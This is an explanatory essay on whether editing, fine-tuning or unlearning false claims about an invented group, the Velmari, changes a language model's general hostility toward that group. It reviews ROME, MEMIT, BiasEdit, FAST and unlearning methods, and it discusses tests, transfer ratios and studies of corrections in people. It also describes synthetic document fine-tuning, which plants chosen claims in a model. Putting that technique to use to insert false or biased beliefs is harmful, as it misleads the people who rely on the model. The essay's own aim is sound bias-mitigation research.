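# Whether editing a language model's false beliefs removes the orientation behind them

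## False beliefs about a group and the orientation behind them

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, an ability it acquires from an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains false and hostile claims about social groups, and some of those claims reappear in the model's output. Developers can counter a particular claim by making a small targeted change inside the model, training it further on better answers, or training it to lose the content. It is much less clear whether any of these methods changes how the model treats the group in general. This matters because nobody can list every false claim about a group in advance.

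A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. They hold whatever the model retains from training. Activations are temporary numbers the model computes for each text as it makes a prediction. An instruction like "avoid stereotypes" changes the activations in that conversation but not the weights, so the old answers can come back once the instruction is gone.

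Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to the wanted reply, adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this across the whole set, often several times. A few hundred examples can be enough. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used about 340 short replies for each training run. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

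### Belief and orientation

Suppose a model asserts twenty false claims about the Velmari, an invented people, many of whom have moved to a neighbouring country. It says, for example, that Velmari tenants wreck the flats they rent, that Velmari clinics forge vaccination records, and that a Velmari family engineered a bank collapse.

A belief here is a pattern of responses in which a model treats a claim as true. Wu and colleagues use the word in a similar functional sense and make no claim about experience. The pattern must extend beyond a single sentence. For example, a model believes that Velmari tenants wreck flats if it agrees with that claim, advises a landlord to ask a Velmari applicant for a double deposit, and guesses that the Velmari tenant broke the window in a story that doesn't say who did.

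An orientation is a general tendency to judge or treat a group well or badly across many claims and tasks. False beliefs about a group can exist without a negative orientation toward it, and vice versa. A model might believe the false claim about the bank collapse and still write fair references for Velmari job applicants. Another might deny all twenty claims when asked but still rank Velmari applicants last, which a test of only the claims would miss.

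A correction to a factual falsehood, such as the claim about the bank collapse, can simply supply the fact. "Velmari are lazy" is instead a stereotype. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), a set of test items about Ukrainian veterans and internally displaced people, defines a stereotype as a generalized association that people apply to members of a group regardless of individual circumstances. It explicitly does not assess whether a claim is statistically true of the group. So correcting a stereotype usually means replacing the generalization with attention to the individual case.

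### Three possible structures

Suppose a developer corrects five of the twenty claims, so that the model endorses each of them 5% of the time instead of 80%. The expected effect on everything else depends on how the beliefs and the orientation are connected.

The model's hostility toward the Velmari may be nothing more than the sum of its twenty negative beliefs about them. If so, editing five of those beliefs should leave its endorsement of the other fifteen at 80%, and average endorsement over all twenty would fall from 80% to about 61%. The model's general rating of the Velmari should improve by roughly a quarter if the beliefs weigh equally, and by more if the developer happened to pick the most damning ones. The developer could then remove the remaining hostility by editing the other fifteen beliefs.

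The false beliefs may instead share a source, something like a general hostility to the Velmari that produces the particular claims. If correcting five of the claims changes that hostility, the other fifteen should weaken too, and the model's decisions about Velmari people should improve, possibly by far more than a quarter. If the correction only blocks those five outputs, the other claims and the decisions will stay the same, and the model can still generate a twenty-first claim that nobody thought to look for.

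Or the model may have learned each claim, and its general way of treating the group, from different stretches of text without forming a strong connection between them. Correcting five claims would then change only those five claims, not how the model generally treats the group.

| Structure | The fifteen untouched claims | General rating and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of beliefs | Stay | Improve by about a quarter |
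| Common source, which the correction reaches | Weaken | Improve, perhaps greatly |
| Common source, which the correction misses | Stay | Stay |
| Separate associations | Stay | Stay |

The last two rows are identical, so a correction that fails to spread does not show that there was nothing behind the claims. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs another test, such as training a model on a few hostile claims and checking whether new ones appear, or changing the suspected source inside the model directly. A mixture is also possible, and probably likely. For example, the claims about crime might share a source that the claim about the bank does not.

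Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable. They reasoned that if training had only linked certain wordings, other responses should change in no consistent direction. If the model had picked up a gloomy or cheerful register, all negative or all positive beliefs should move together. If it had acquired the belief, responses should move towards that belief in particular. Their results favoured the third explanation, but they trained models into a belief, which is different from training them out of one. The register explanation can also apply to groups. A model that has become nicer about everybody will seem to have lost its hostility to the Velmari if a tester asks only about them.

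### Five levels of testing

Five kinds of test follow, in rough order of distance from the correction.

1. Paraphrases put the corrected claim in other words or another language. A model that rejects "Velmari tenants wreck flats" and accepts "landlords lose money on Velmari renters because of the damage" has barely learned the correction.
2. Other claims about the same group come next. These are the held-out claims, which played no part in the correction and do not paraphrase any claim that did.
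3. Other groups show whether the change concerns the Velmari at all, or a general tone, or perhaps a hostility that has moved on to somebody else.
4. Other tasks include choosing between two tenants, writing a reference or answering questions about a short story.
5. Unstated measures look for bias in associations, in decisions and in internal activity when the model's direct answers are clean.

Distinguishing paraphrases from held-out claims is harder than it seems. "Velmari live off benefits" and "Velmari avoid paid work" are different sentences but arguably the same claim. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the correction will appear to generalize to a new claim when the model has only retained it for the claim it was trained on. Makovska and colleagues deal with this by splitting their material by underlying claim, so that a claim's paraphrases, its versions about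 the other group, and its variants by demographic profile or language all stay on the same side of the split.

Even when test items are cleanly separated from the training text, some resemble it more than others. In one of the models that Wu and colleagues trained, the third of test items that most resembled the training text shifted by 39 percentage points, and the third that least resembled it shifted by 15. Resemblance explained little of the variation between individual items, but testing only the closest items would still have produced a much larger measured shift.

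### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how far the effect of the corrections spreads. It is the change on the held-out items divided by the change on the corrected items.

In an invented example, a model endorses all twenty claims about the Velmari 80% of the time before the correction. Afterwards it endorses the five corrected claims 5% of the time, a fall of 75 points, and the fifteen held-out claims 65% of the time, a fall of 15 points. The transfer ratio is the fall on held-out claims divided by the fall on corrected claims, which is 15/75, or 0.2. Both the sum account and the separate-associations account predict a ratio of 0, while a ratio near 1 would suggest that the correction had changed something the claims share.

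One precedent is the "cross-level ratio" in Wu and colleagues, which divides the shift on kinds of question that the training left out by the shift on the kind it included. It ranged from 0.70 to 1.38 across ten models. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a proportion. It is also unreliable when the correction had little effect, because the denominator is then small and chance variation can change the ratio a lot. And a held-out claim that the model endorsed only 10% of the time before the correction can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Reporting both shifts alongside the ratio avoids most of the confusion.

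A worse problem is that the ratio can be high even when fine-tuning has failed to improve the model's orientation towards anyone. Suppose fine-tuning has taught the model to decline every question about the Velmari. Endorsement drops from 80% to 0% on all twenty claims, and the ratio is a perfect 1. The ratio is also 1 if fine-tuning has damaged the model so badly that it answers yes-or-no questions at random, because endorsement then drops from 80% to 50% on all twenty claims.

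Refusal is the easier failure to catch. Testers can count refusals and "I don't know" answers separately instead of scoring them as rejections, or remove the option and see what the model picks. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on reactions written from a belief of being incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Without that option, their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, so the training had changed how often they abstained rather than what they knew. Similarly, a model that politely refuses to answer could still accept a hostile claim about a group.

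Including true statements in the test shows whether the model has merely learned to deny claims about the group, as it has if it now rejects "many Velmari work in shipping", which is true in the invented case. A more demanding version of this control uses questions whose text contains the answer. In one item that Makovska and colleagues wrote, two people return rented apartments, and the one with displaced status has broken a wardrobe door and scratched the table. Asked who damaged the furniture, a model should name that person. When the text doesn't indicate who did it, the model should answer that there is not enough information. A model that has lost the stereotype gets both versions right, while one that merely avoids saying anything bad about displaced people gets the version with the evidence wrong.

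To check for general damage, testers need material unrelated to the stereotype. Makovska and colleagues pair each stereotypical sentence with an ordinary sentence about the same group in an everyday situation, so that testers can see whether the model's handling of the group as a whole has collapsed. They also warn that editing may push a model toward the opposite generalization. If the model's output now states that Velmari never steal, one stereotype has replaced another, but a count of hostile claims would not detect it.

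Fine-tuning may also change a model's answers regardless of its content. To control for this, researchers can train a second copy of the model on neutral material for the same length of time and subtract its changes. Wu and colleagues found that training on emotionally neutral replies raised the share of answers expressing a belief in one's own worth by 14 to 24 points. In the invented example, suppose neutral training alone lowers endorsement of all twenty claims by 10 points. Correcting the false beliefs then accounts for 65 points on the targeted claims and 5 on the held-out claims, and the ratio falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

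### Corrections in people

Psychologists and political scientists have asked the same question about human beings for longer, and their answers do not agree.

The most direct test comes from Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they surveyed American adults and kept the 1,224 who rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories as more likely true than not. Each participant described the belief and the evidence for it in their own words and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group talked with a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to argue them out of the theory with facts. The second talked with it about working from home. The third did the same, then read a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy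 theory, with no counter-evidence.

The debunking conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 13.1 points relative to the irrelevant conversation, and by 9.3 points relative to the bare warning. Favourability towards Jews, also measured from 0 to 100, changed by only 0.95 points relative to the irrelevant conversation, well within chance. But among the 266 participants who had rated Jews below 50 at the start, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the irrelevant conversation.

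So most of these believers held a hostile false belief about Jews without reporting that they disliked them, and a correction had little room to improve their attitude. Rabb and colleagues take the gain among the other participants as a sign that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice, which is close to the sum account. That reading is reasonable but not the only one, because the chatbot did more than remove a claim. One example argument that Rand lists in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues* is that the Soros family's large charitable giving is hard to reconcile with pure self-interest. An argument like that could by itself make someone feel warmer towards the group.

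The researchers recontacted the participants about five weeks later, and 896 returned. They estimated that 49% of each person's immediate change in belief remained, as did 53% of the change in favourability among those who had begun unfavourable. A simpler comparison of the groups at that point still showed an effect on belief but no significant effect on favourability, perhaps because the unfavourable group was small. I would not rely heavily on the evidence that the attitude change lasted.

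Many of the claims supporting the six theories also came from very few people. Among participants who discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the population, 60% of the distinct supporting claims were each made by only one person. Immediately after the conversation, participants re-rated the theory they had discussed but not the other five, so the immediate results measure attitudes but not belief in claims the conversation had not addressed.

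Most of the older experiments changed people's beliefs but not their attitudes. For *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) ran seven survey experiments over 11 years that told Americans how large the immigrant population really was. In one of them, as Sides reports on Good Authority, estimates fell by six points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among those whose guess the researchers explicitly corrected. Attitudes to immigration did not consistently change. The researchers suggest that the inflated estimates may result from the attitude instead of causing it, which is the common-source account.

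Population size is a fairly neutral fact, though, and someone can learn that there are fewer immigrants than they thought without learning anything good about them. Sides cites another study in which a broader set of facts, including how immigrants fare economically and linguistically, did raise support for immigration. But in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected beliefs about welfare use by Mexican immigrants, a much more charged subject, and still found a muted effect.

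Fact-checks of politicians show the same gap. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people a correction of Donald Trump's 2016 claims about rising crime. Among his supporters in one sample, the average rating of the trend in crime fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, but their opinion of Trump did not measurably change. This is weaker evidence about groups, because the orientation is toward one man and the false claims were his own statements about crime, not claims about him.

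Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, come closer to testing whether correcting one belief changes others. They debunked a false claim about ballot problems in Arizona, and belief in it dropped by 0.27 on a four-point scale. Confidence in national elections and beliefs about fraud in them did not measurably change. About half the participants already had the highest possible confidence in the 2022 election, so theirs could not rise. Carey and colleagues also describe exceptions in earlier work, where people became less hostile to voters of the opposing party after learning that they had overestimated those voters' support for undemocratic practices.

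An attitude can persist after a person fully accepts a correction. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it had been effectively discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Her earlier dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an affective echo, the accusation affects the person's evaluation more than the correction does. In a cognitive echo, the person accepts that the accusation is false but reasons that other accusations are now more likely to be true.

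These participants encountered an argument, and they could accept the fact but find another reason for their attitude. Editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights directly, so a correction might have a broader effect on a model than an argument has on a person. It might also have a narrower one, changing the model's answer to one question but none of the conclusions a person would draw from that answer.

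## How editing, fine-tuning and unlearning change what a model says

Every method described here changes a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what the developer wants on a chosen set of texts. When the developer corrects a claim about Velmari tenants, the loss usually doesn't measure what the model says about Velmari clinics or how it writes references for Velmari job applicants. Those outputs can still change, but only as a side effect, because they depend on some of the same weights as the corrected claim.

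### Fine-tuning on replies and on documents

To fine-tune the model, a developer might write prompts about Velmari tenants and replies that judge each tenant on their own record. The loss for each token (a word or part of one) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A token predicted with 10% probability has a loss of 2.3, and one predicted with 90% probability has a loss of 0.1. Training lowers the total loss over all the replies.

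The model could lower this loss by learning that the words "Velmari tenants" call for a cautious answer, or by becoming less hostile to the Velmari, and both would score equally well on the training set. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2024) lists fine-tuning among the techniques that lack precise control over what changes. This imprecision might help with a prejudice behind several claims, because a less precise change is more likely to reach the other claims, but it is also more likely to damage something else.

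One variant that targets groups directly is counterfactual data augmentation, which *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as swapping the words that mark a group, such as "he" and "she", and training the model on the altered text. For the Velmari, every sentence about a Velmari tenant would be repeated with a tenant from the majority population. This pushes the model to predict the same continuation for both, but only on subjects the sentences cover.

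Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on ordinary-looking texts instead of prompts and replies. The developer first writes a short account of a world in which the chosen claim is true. The claim might be that bad property loans brought down the bank and the Velmari family had nothing to do with it. A language model then proposes documents that would exist in that world, such as news reports, a textbook chapter and a forum argument, and writes many versions of each. The developer discards drafts that contradict the account, then fine-tunes the target model to predict every token of the remaining documents, as it predicted human text in its original training.

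The claim appears in many settings, so memorizing one sentence lowers the loss very little. But the loss also covers everything else in the documents, which complicates testing. If auditors in one of the news reports find the vaccination records of Velmari clinics in order, the claim about the clinics is no longer held out. So a tester has to search the documents for every test claim.

### Rewriting one association with ROME

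Model editing is meant to be more exact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". To replace Seattle with Paris, they first looked for where the model recalls the fact.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activations at each token separately. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a factual prompt and added noise to the subject so that the model could no longer answer correctly. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the right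 answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect ran through the MLPs.

Zhang and colleagues caution that this kind of search tends to find areas tied to the entity rather than to the whole fact. For a claim about the Velmari, it might find where the model processes the word "Velmari", which may not be where it stores anything about wrecked flats.

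ROME treats the second weight matrix of one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the list of numbers that enters the matrix at some token, and the value is what comes out. The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one.
- kₑ is the key of the edited subject. Meng and colleagues put short random texts in front of the subject, record the key at the subject's last token each time, and take the average.
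- vₑ is the new value, the output that W′ should give for that key.
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys k, which they estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions keys commonly take. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the change that the edit needs, vₑ − Wkₑ, divided by a single number so that W′kₑ comes out as exactly vₑ.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row.

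To choose vₑ, the program searches for an output that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "{subject} is a". Meng and colleagues included this penalty to preserve the model's understanding of what the subject is.

The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other input. An input with key k receives the same change in output, multiplied by (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). Suppose C is the identity matrix and the edited key is (1, 0). An input with key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with the edited key, so it receives 60% of the change. An input with key (0, 1) is orthogonal to the edited key and receives none.

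In a real model C matters a good deal, because it discounts overlap in directions that many keys share. For example, the edited key might be (1, 1), where the first number is large for peoples in general and the second only for the Velmari. If C is the identity, another people with the key (1, 0) receives half the change that the Velmari do. If the first direction is common in ordinary text, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that share falls to a tenth.

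### What the formula implies for a group

Two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key, because ROME computes the key from the subject alone. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that the cosine similarity of two such keys approaches 1 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Rewording the subject breaks the match. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured overlap with C taken into account, on a scale where the original key scores 1. For rephrased subjects, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", overlap generally fell below 0.4. Long unrelated text around the subject reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. The keys of some distinct entities, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped when they should not have.

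These measurements all concern named entities, so the following claims about social groups are inferred from the formula. Claims that name the same group in the same way should share much of the key, so an edit to one will alter the layer's output for the others. But unstated bias often works through indirect cues, such as a first name or dialect. A story about a tenant who has a typically Velmari first name or writes in Velmari dialect may never produce a similar key, and the edit would then barely affect the layer's output for it.

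Even the keys for "Velmari tenants" and "Velmari clinics" may overlap less than expected, because each key comes from the last token of the subject, here "tenants" or "clinics". Whoever runs the edit has to decide what counts as the subject, and the choice isn't obvious for claims that aren't simple facts. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action.

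A question can also share the key without its answer changing. The program chose the new value to alter what the model says about flats. A question about vaccination records for the same subject receives the same added numbers, but they may have no effect on what later layers compute about vaccination. The term that keeps the model's continuation of "{subject} is a" steady also works against any broad improvement. If the model tends to continue "A Velmari is a" with "thief", the search for a new value favours one that preserves that continuation.

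ROME also requires a replacement object. One is easy to choose for a fact about the Space Needle, but "Velmari tenants wreck the flats they rent" has no obvious replacement. A developer who swaps "wreck" for "look after" writes the opposite stereotype into the model.

### Many facts at once with MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method named MEMIT. It adds to each edited matrix the change

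Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the change in output that each fact still needs. C₀ has the same role as C but is multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect old memories against new ones.

ROME stores the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new memories. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. In the toy case with one edited key of length 1 and C₀ as the identity, MEMIT makes half the intended change at the edited key and 30% of it at an input whose dot product with that key is 0.6. In practice, MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It makes a sixth of the needed change at the first layer, recomputes what remains, makes a fifth of that at the next, and so on. After Meng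 and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J this way, the model answered correctly for 96.7% of them.

Those facts mostly concerned different subjects. A developer with five corrections about the Velmari has five values to store for one subject, which is the case these methods handle worst. As *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains, MEMIT then has to map one key to several conflicting values. Five ROME edits in a row leave exactly the fifth value at the shared key, so the first four corrections survive only to the extent that this value also conveys them. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the general rule that each later edit disturbs an earlier one in proportion to the overlap between their keys, so the earliest edits suffer most. Duan and colleagues found that in three models, ROME, MEMIT and a related method all did much worse on several facts about one subject than on the same number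 of facts about different subjects.

So the overlap that might spread a correction to other claims about a group also lets corrections overwrite each other. Splitting the group into narrower subjects, such as "Velmari tenants" and "Velmari clinics", should reduce the overwriting, but corrections would probably spread less too.

### Equalizing a stereotype

BiasEdit, the method of Xu and colleagues, needs no replacement because it aims to make the model equally likely to produce a stereotype and its opposite. It uses sets of three sentences, each containing a stereotype, its opposite and a meaningless control. In one set, girls are "more soft", "more determined" and "more fish" than boys.

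Each edited layer has its own editor, a small separate network that produces the changes to that layer's weights. The editor takes as input the gradient of the loss on a batch of sentences with respect to those weights, and outputs a shift that is added to them. Training updates only the editors and keeps the language model's own weights frozen. In Llama 3 8B, the shifts are applied to the last linear layer of the MLPs in the final two blocks.

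The loss has two terms. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match.

- The debiasing loss is KL(stereotype ‖ opposite) + KL(opposite ‖ stereotype), computed after the edit. It reaches zero when the model treats both sentences alike.
- The retention loss is KL(before ‖ after) on the meaningless sentence, multiplied by a constant. It keeps the model from learning to accept nonsense.

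Neither term covers true claims about the group, decisions about its members or stereotypes outside the batch. Xu and colleagues train the editors on one set of sentences and evaluate them on another, but the editors compute their edits from the test sentences themselves. The test sentences are therefore new to the editors, but they are still corrected items rather than held-out claims.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) designed FAST, short for Fairness-Stamp, out of concern that debiasing can make a model too indifferent between groups. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, they point out that a model should not consider mothers and fathers equally likely to give birth. They therefore treat each stereotype as a separate piece of knowledge with the same three parts as a fact. In an example from an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation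 from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the subject is "Black people", the relation is "are more likely to" and the object is "commit a crime". Each triplet is paired with a counterfactual that changes either the subject, here to "white people", or the object, here to "compliance".

The method runs the model on the biased prompt and on its partner, then restores the biased activations one layer at a time. FAST inserts a small two-layer network at the layer that does most to bring back the biased prediction, and adds the network's output to the layer's own. The original weights don't change. FAST trains the new network to shrink the gap between the probabilities of the biased statement and its partner, while two penalties discourage changes to other predictions. One penalty covers the other predictions for the same prompt. The second covers predictions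 for "{subject} is", much as in ROME, and Chen and colleagues include it to retain the model's perception of different social groups.

That second penalty makes sense for mothers and fathers, but for a group the model dislikes in general, it preserves any dislike that appears in the continuation. FAST assumes that bias consists of individual pieces of knowledge, which is close to the sum account. If a model's hostility had a common source, FAST's loss would put little pressure on the model to change that source.

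It also matters what the loss compares. Suppose a model continues "Velmari tenants are" with "destructive" 30% of the time and "careful" 10% of the time, and does the same for tenants from every other group. A loss that compares the two descriptions would penalize the 20-point gap, while a loss that compares the groups would penalize nothing. The second seems the better measure of prejudice against the Velmari.

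### Unlearning

The simplest form of unlearning is gradient ascent, which is fine-tuning in reverse. The developer collects a forget set, such as the hostile claims about the Velmari, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the loss on it. This loss has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss by 2.3, as much as cutting it from 10% to 1% does. The program therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped making the claims, which can leave the model unable to write coherent text.

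Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to give a text a lower probability, and the push weakens as that probability falls. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses NPO in a method called BiasUnlearn. Its forget loss can be written as (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), where β is a constant and r is the probability the model now gives the text divided by the probability the original model gave it. With β set to 1, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent, then falls to 18% of that strength when the text has become ten times less likely and to 2% when it has become a hundred times less likely.

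BiasUnlearn adds two more terms to the loss. One is ordinary fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences, which trains the model on what to say instead. The other is a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model. Since forgetting a stereotype and learning its opposite both move the model away from the stereotype, it can end up preferring the opposite. Liu and colleagues slow this down by putting a few anti-stereotypical sentences into the forget set. They also track how often the model prefers the stereotype, and if the rate for some type of bias drops below 50%, they reverse the training by swapping the forget set and the fine-tuning set.

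Liu and colleagues want the probability of a word to be the same whichever group the sentence is about. "Unlearning" is a little misleading as a name for this, because the aim is not to delete anything. A model could meet that aim on every training sentence and still hold a low opinion of the Velmari. The drift penalty could even help preserve that opinion. If the supposedly unrelated text includes stories with Velmari characters, the penalty keeps the model telling them as it did before.

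### Edits as belief revision

If none of these losses specifies what should happen to claims the edit doesn't target, the right outcome has to be defined separately. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing poses the same problem as belief revision, the long-standing philosophical study of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. They prefer a Bayesian standard, in which the agent holds each belief to some degree and new evidence shifts that degree according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

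On this view, the consequences of an edit depend on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that all ravens are black. If every raven seen so far was black, learning that an unseen object is a green apple proves the claim when it was the last unseen object, but provides almost no evidence when billions remain. Two agents can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact. To judge whether an edited model has reacted sensibly, a tester needs to know what it believed before the edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had checked this.

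They doubt that current methods revise beliefs at all. Models are trained to predict text from a fixed dataset, which gives them little practice in revising beliefs, so it isn't obvious why a few more steps of the same training would cause a rational update. However, models sometimes learn more readily from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence that they can update rationally. A model may also have no single set of beliefs to revise. If it imitates many kinds of author, an edit might correct what it says when imitating an encyclopedist without changing what it says when imitating a bigot. Most tests of editing turn true answers into false ones, although earlier work found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes.

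The argument in Hase and colleagues' paper can be extended to prejudiced background beliefs, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 90% confident that the Velmari are generally dishonest, and an edit teaches it that the Velmari family did not engineer the bank collapse. Suppose also that the probability of the family's innocence was 20% if the Velmari are dishonest and 95% if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in the prejudice should fall from 90% to about 65%, and its confidence in the other hostile claims should fall too. If the model started at 99%, its confidence in the prejudice should fall only to about 95%, so a very prejudiced model can accept the correction, reason perfectly and hardly change.

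The outcome can be worse, because an edit comes with no source or supporting evidence, which Hase and colleagues call the problem of missing context. The model might treat the correction as news that a court cleared the family. If it believes that the Velmari control the courts, it would expect that verdict either way, and its confidence should stay at 90%. If it thinks the verdict is 1.5 times as likely in a country with corrupt Velmari judges as in one without, its confidence should rise to 93%. The cognitive echo that Thorson described in people follows the same pattern.

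When a correction fails to spread, the editing method may have failed, or the model may have stayed consistent with its prejudice. Measuring the model's general beliefs about the group before the edit would help distinguish these cases. In the second case, consistency can't be the goal, because the developer wants to remove the prejudice, and the corrected claim doesn't entail that the prejudice is false.

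It is also hard to find an outside standard for judging edits. Hase and colleagues trained a small model on sentences about an artificial world and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same sentences. When they compared the two after each edit, they found that the model almost never changed the other facts that should have changed as a result. This is a fair test for facts about schools and occupations. But if the sentences had been full of hostile claims about the Velmari, the ideal reasoner would have learned the hostility too, and an edited model that matched it perfectly would still be prejudiced.

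## How far a factual correction spreads to related facts

Factual edits give the clearest test of spread because the answers that should change with them can be checked. A model that learns that bad property loans ruined a bank should also change its account of who owes the savers compensation. The small model that Hase and colleagues edited almost never made changes of this kind. Other researchers' results with much larger models depend heavily on how they changed the model and how they asked the questions.

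### Four standard measures

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it completes "Harbour Bank collapsed because of" with "bad property loans" instead of "a Velmari family". Researchers usually judge such an edit by its success, generality, locality and portability.

| Measure | Test question | Good result | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | "Harbour Bank collapsed because of" | "bad property loans" | The model may have learned only this wording |
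| Generality | "What brought Harbour Bank down?" | The same answer | The model may still say that the family owes the savers compensation |
| Locality | "In which city was Harbour Bank based?" | The same answer as before the edit | Damage to facts outside the sample |
| Portability | "Who regulates the business that ruined Harbour Bank?" | The regulator of property lending | Anything that does not follow from the new fact |

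Locality scores depend on which unrelated facts the tester picks. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited facts with MEMIT and then asked for a different fact about the same subject. The three models they report on favoured the inserted answer over the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. When they kept the relation but changed the subject, the figure was only 18% to 21%. In the bank example, the first kind of error would be completing "Harbour Bank was founded by" with "bad property loans".

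This error could be mistaken for a change of orientation. If an edit makes a model mention well-kept flats whenever Velmari tenants come up, the model will also make fewer hostile statements about them on other topics. A tester who counts only hostile statements would conclude from the drop that the correction had spread to related facts.

### Ripple effects

The concern about implied facts goes back to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced a set of tests called RippleEdits and the term "ripple effects" for the further updates an edit requires. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates several of the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

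- The profession of Prince's sibling should become the new sibling's profession.
- The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change as well, because Prince founded it.
- Prince's full name should lead to the same new sibling as "Prince" does.
- Prince's mother should stay the same.

RippleEdits also tests whether the model draws conclusions from the relation itself (if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Prince should also be that person's sibling) and whether it keeps other answers that are still correct, such as Prince's other siblings. The right answer may not be obvious if the new sibling has a different mother in real life, since the model could treat the two as half-siblings or give one of them a new mother.

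In 2023, the leading editing methods often failed to update facts implied by the edit. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that questions combining two facts were the hardest, and performance fell further as questions required more steps.

Newer methods do better on some of these tests. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known entities, made with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts its changes to directions that should leave stored facts unchanged. AlphaEdit scored 100% on questions about alternative names, compared with 13% for MEMIT. On questions about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession, AlphaEdit scored 48% and MEMIT 26%. Both scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through another fact, like the one about Paisley Park Records. SUIT's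 own method also scored zero on these, so the questions or the scoring may partly explain the result.

These scores are hard to compare because, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, RippleEdits counts only the edits that pass an initial check. A method that succeeds only on easy edits is therefore scored only on those. In the paper's own experiments, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method.

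*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, on average across typical methods, edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost a correct answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. An edit with these effects might weaken other false claims about the Velmari but also make the model lose correct answers about them.

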